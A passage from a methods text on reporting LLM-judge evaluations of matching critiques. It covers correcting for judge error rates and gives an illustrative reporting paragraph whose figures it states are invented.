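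The statistical papers give more specific advice on reporting. Fiedler asks researchers to state whether a result is raw or corrected, give the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and say which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. Arawjo also asks for the exact model version and prompt, how the researchers chose the labelled items, and how well the human raters agreed.

Arawjo also argues that researchers should correct the results even when agreement is high. In simulations of yes-or-no verdicts with a biased judge, tests produced false findings about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%, even with a kappa of .81. High agreement limits the number of errors, but a consistent bias in a few verdicts can still create a difference between two groups.

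A study that follows this advice could summarise its matching in one paragraph. If it compares critics, it should give the error rates for each one. The example below uses the invented labels from the start of this section, and its other figures are also invented.

> Two critiques match if they make the same criticism of the same part of the paper. We fixed this rule and the prompt before sampling, and the appendix gives both, along with the model version. The judge compared 20,000 pairs of critiques from 80 papers and called 6.0% a match. Two researchers in the field independently labelled 800 of these pairs without knowing the critiques' source or the judge's verdict, and a third settled disagreements. We oversampled reported matches and near misses and weighted the results accordingly. Alpha was .78 (95% interval .70 to .85) between the two researchers and .64 (.56 to .72) between the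 judge and the final labels. The judge found 81% of true matches and wrongly matched 2.8% of other pairs. The corrected match rate is 4.1% (3.0% to 5.3%, from resampling whole papers). With a second developer's model as the judge, the corrected rate is 3.9%. If a shared target is enough for a match, the uncorrected rate is 14.1%. The judge matched 4 of 3,000 pairs from different papers.
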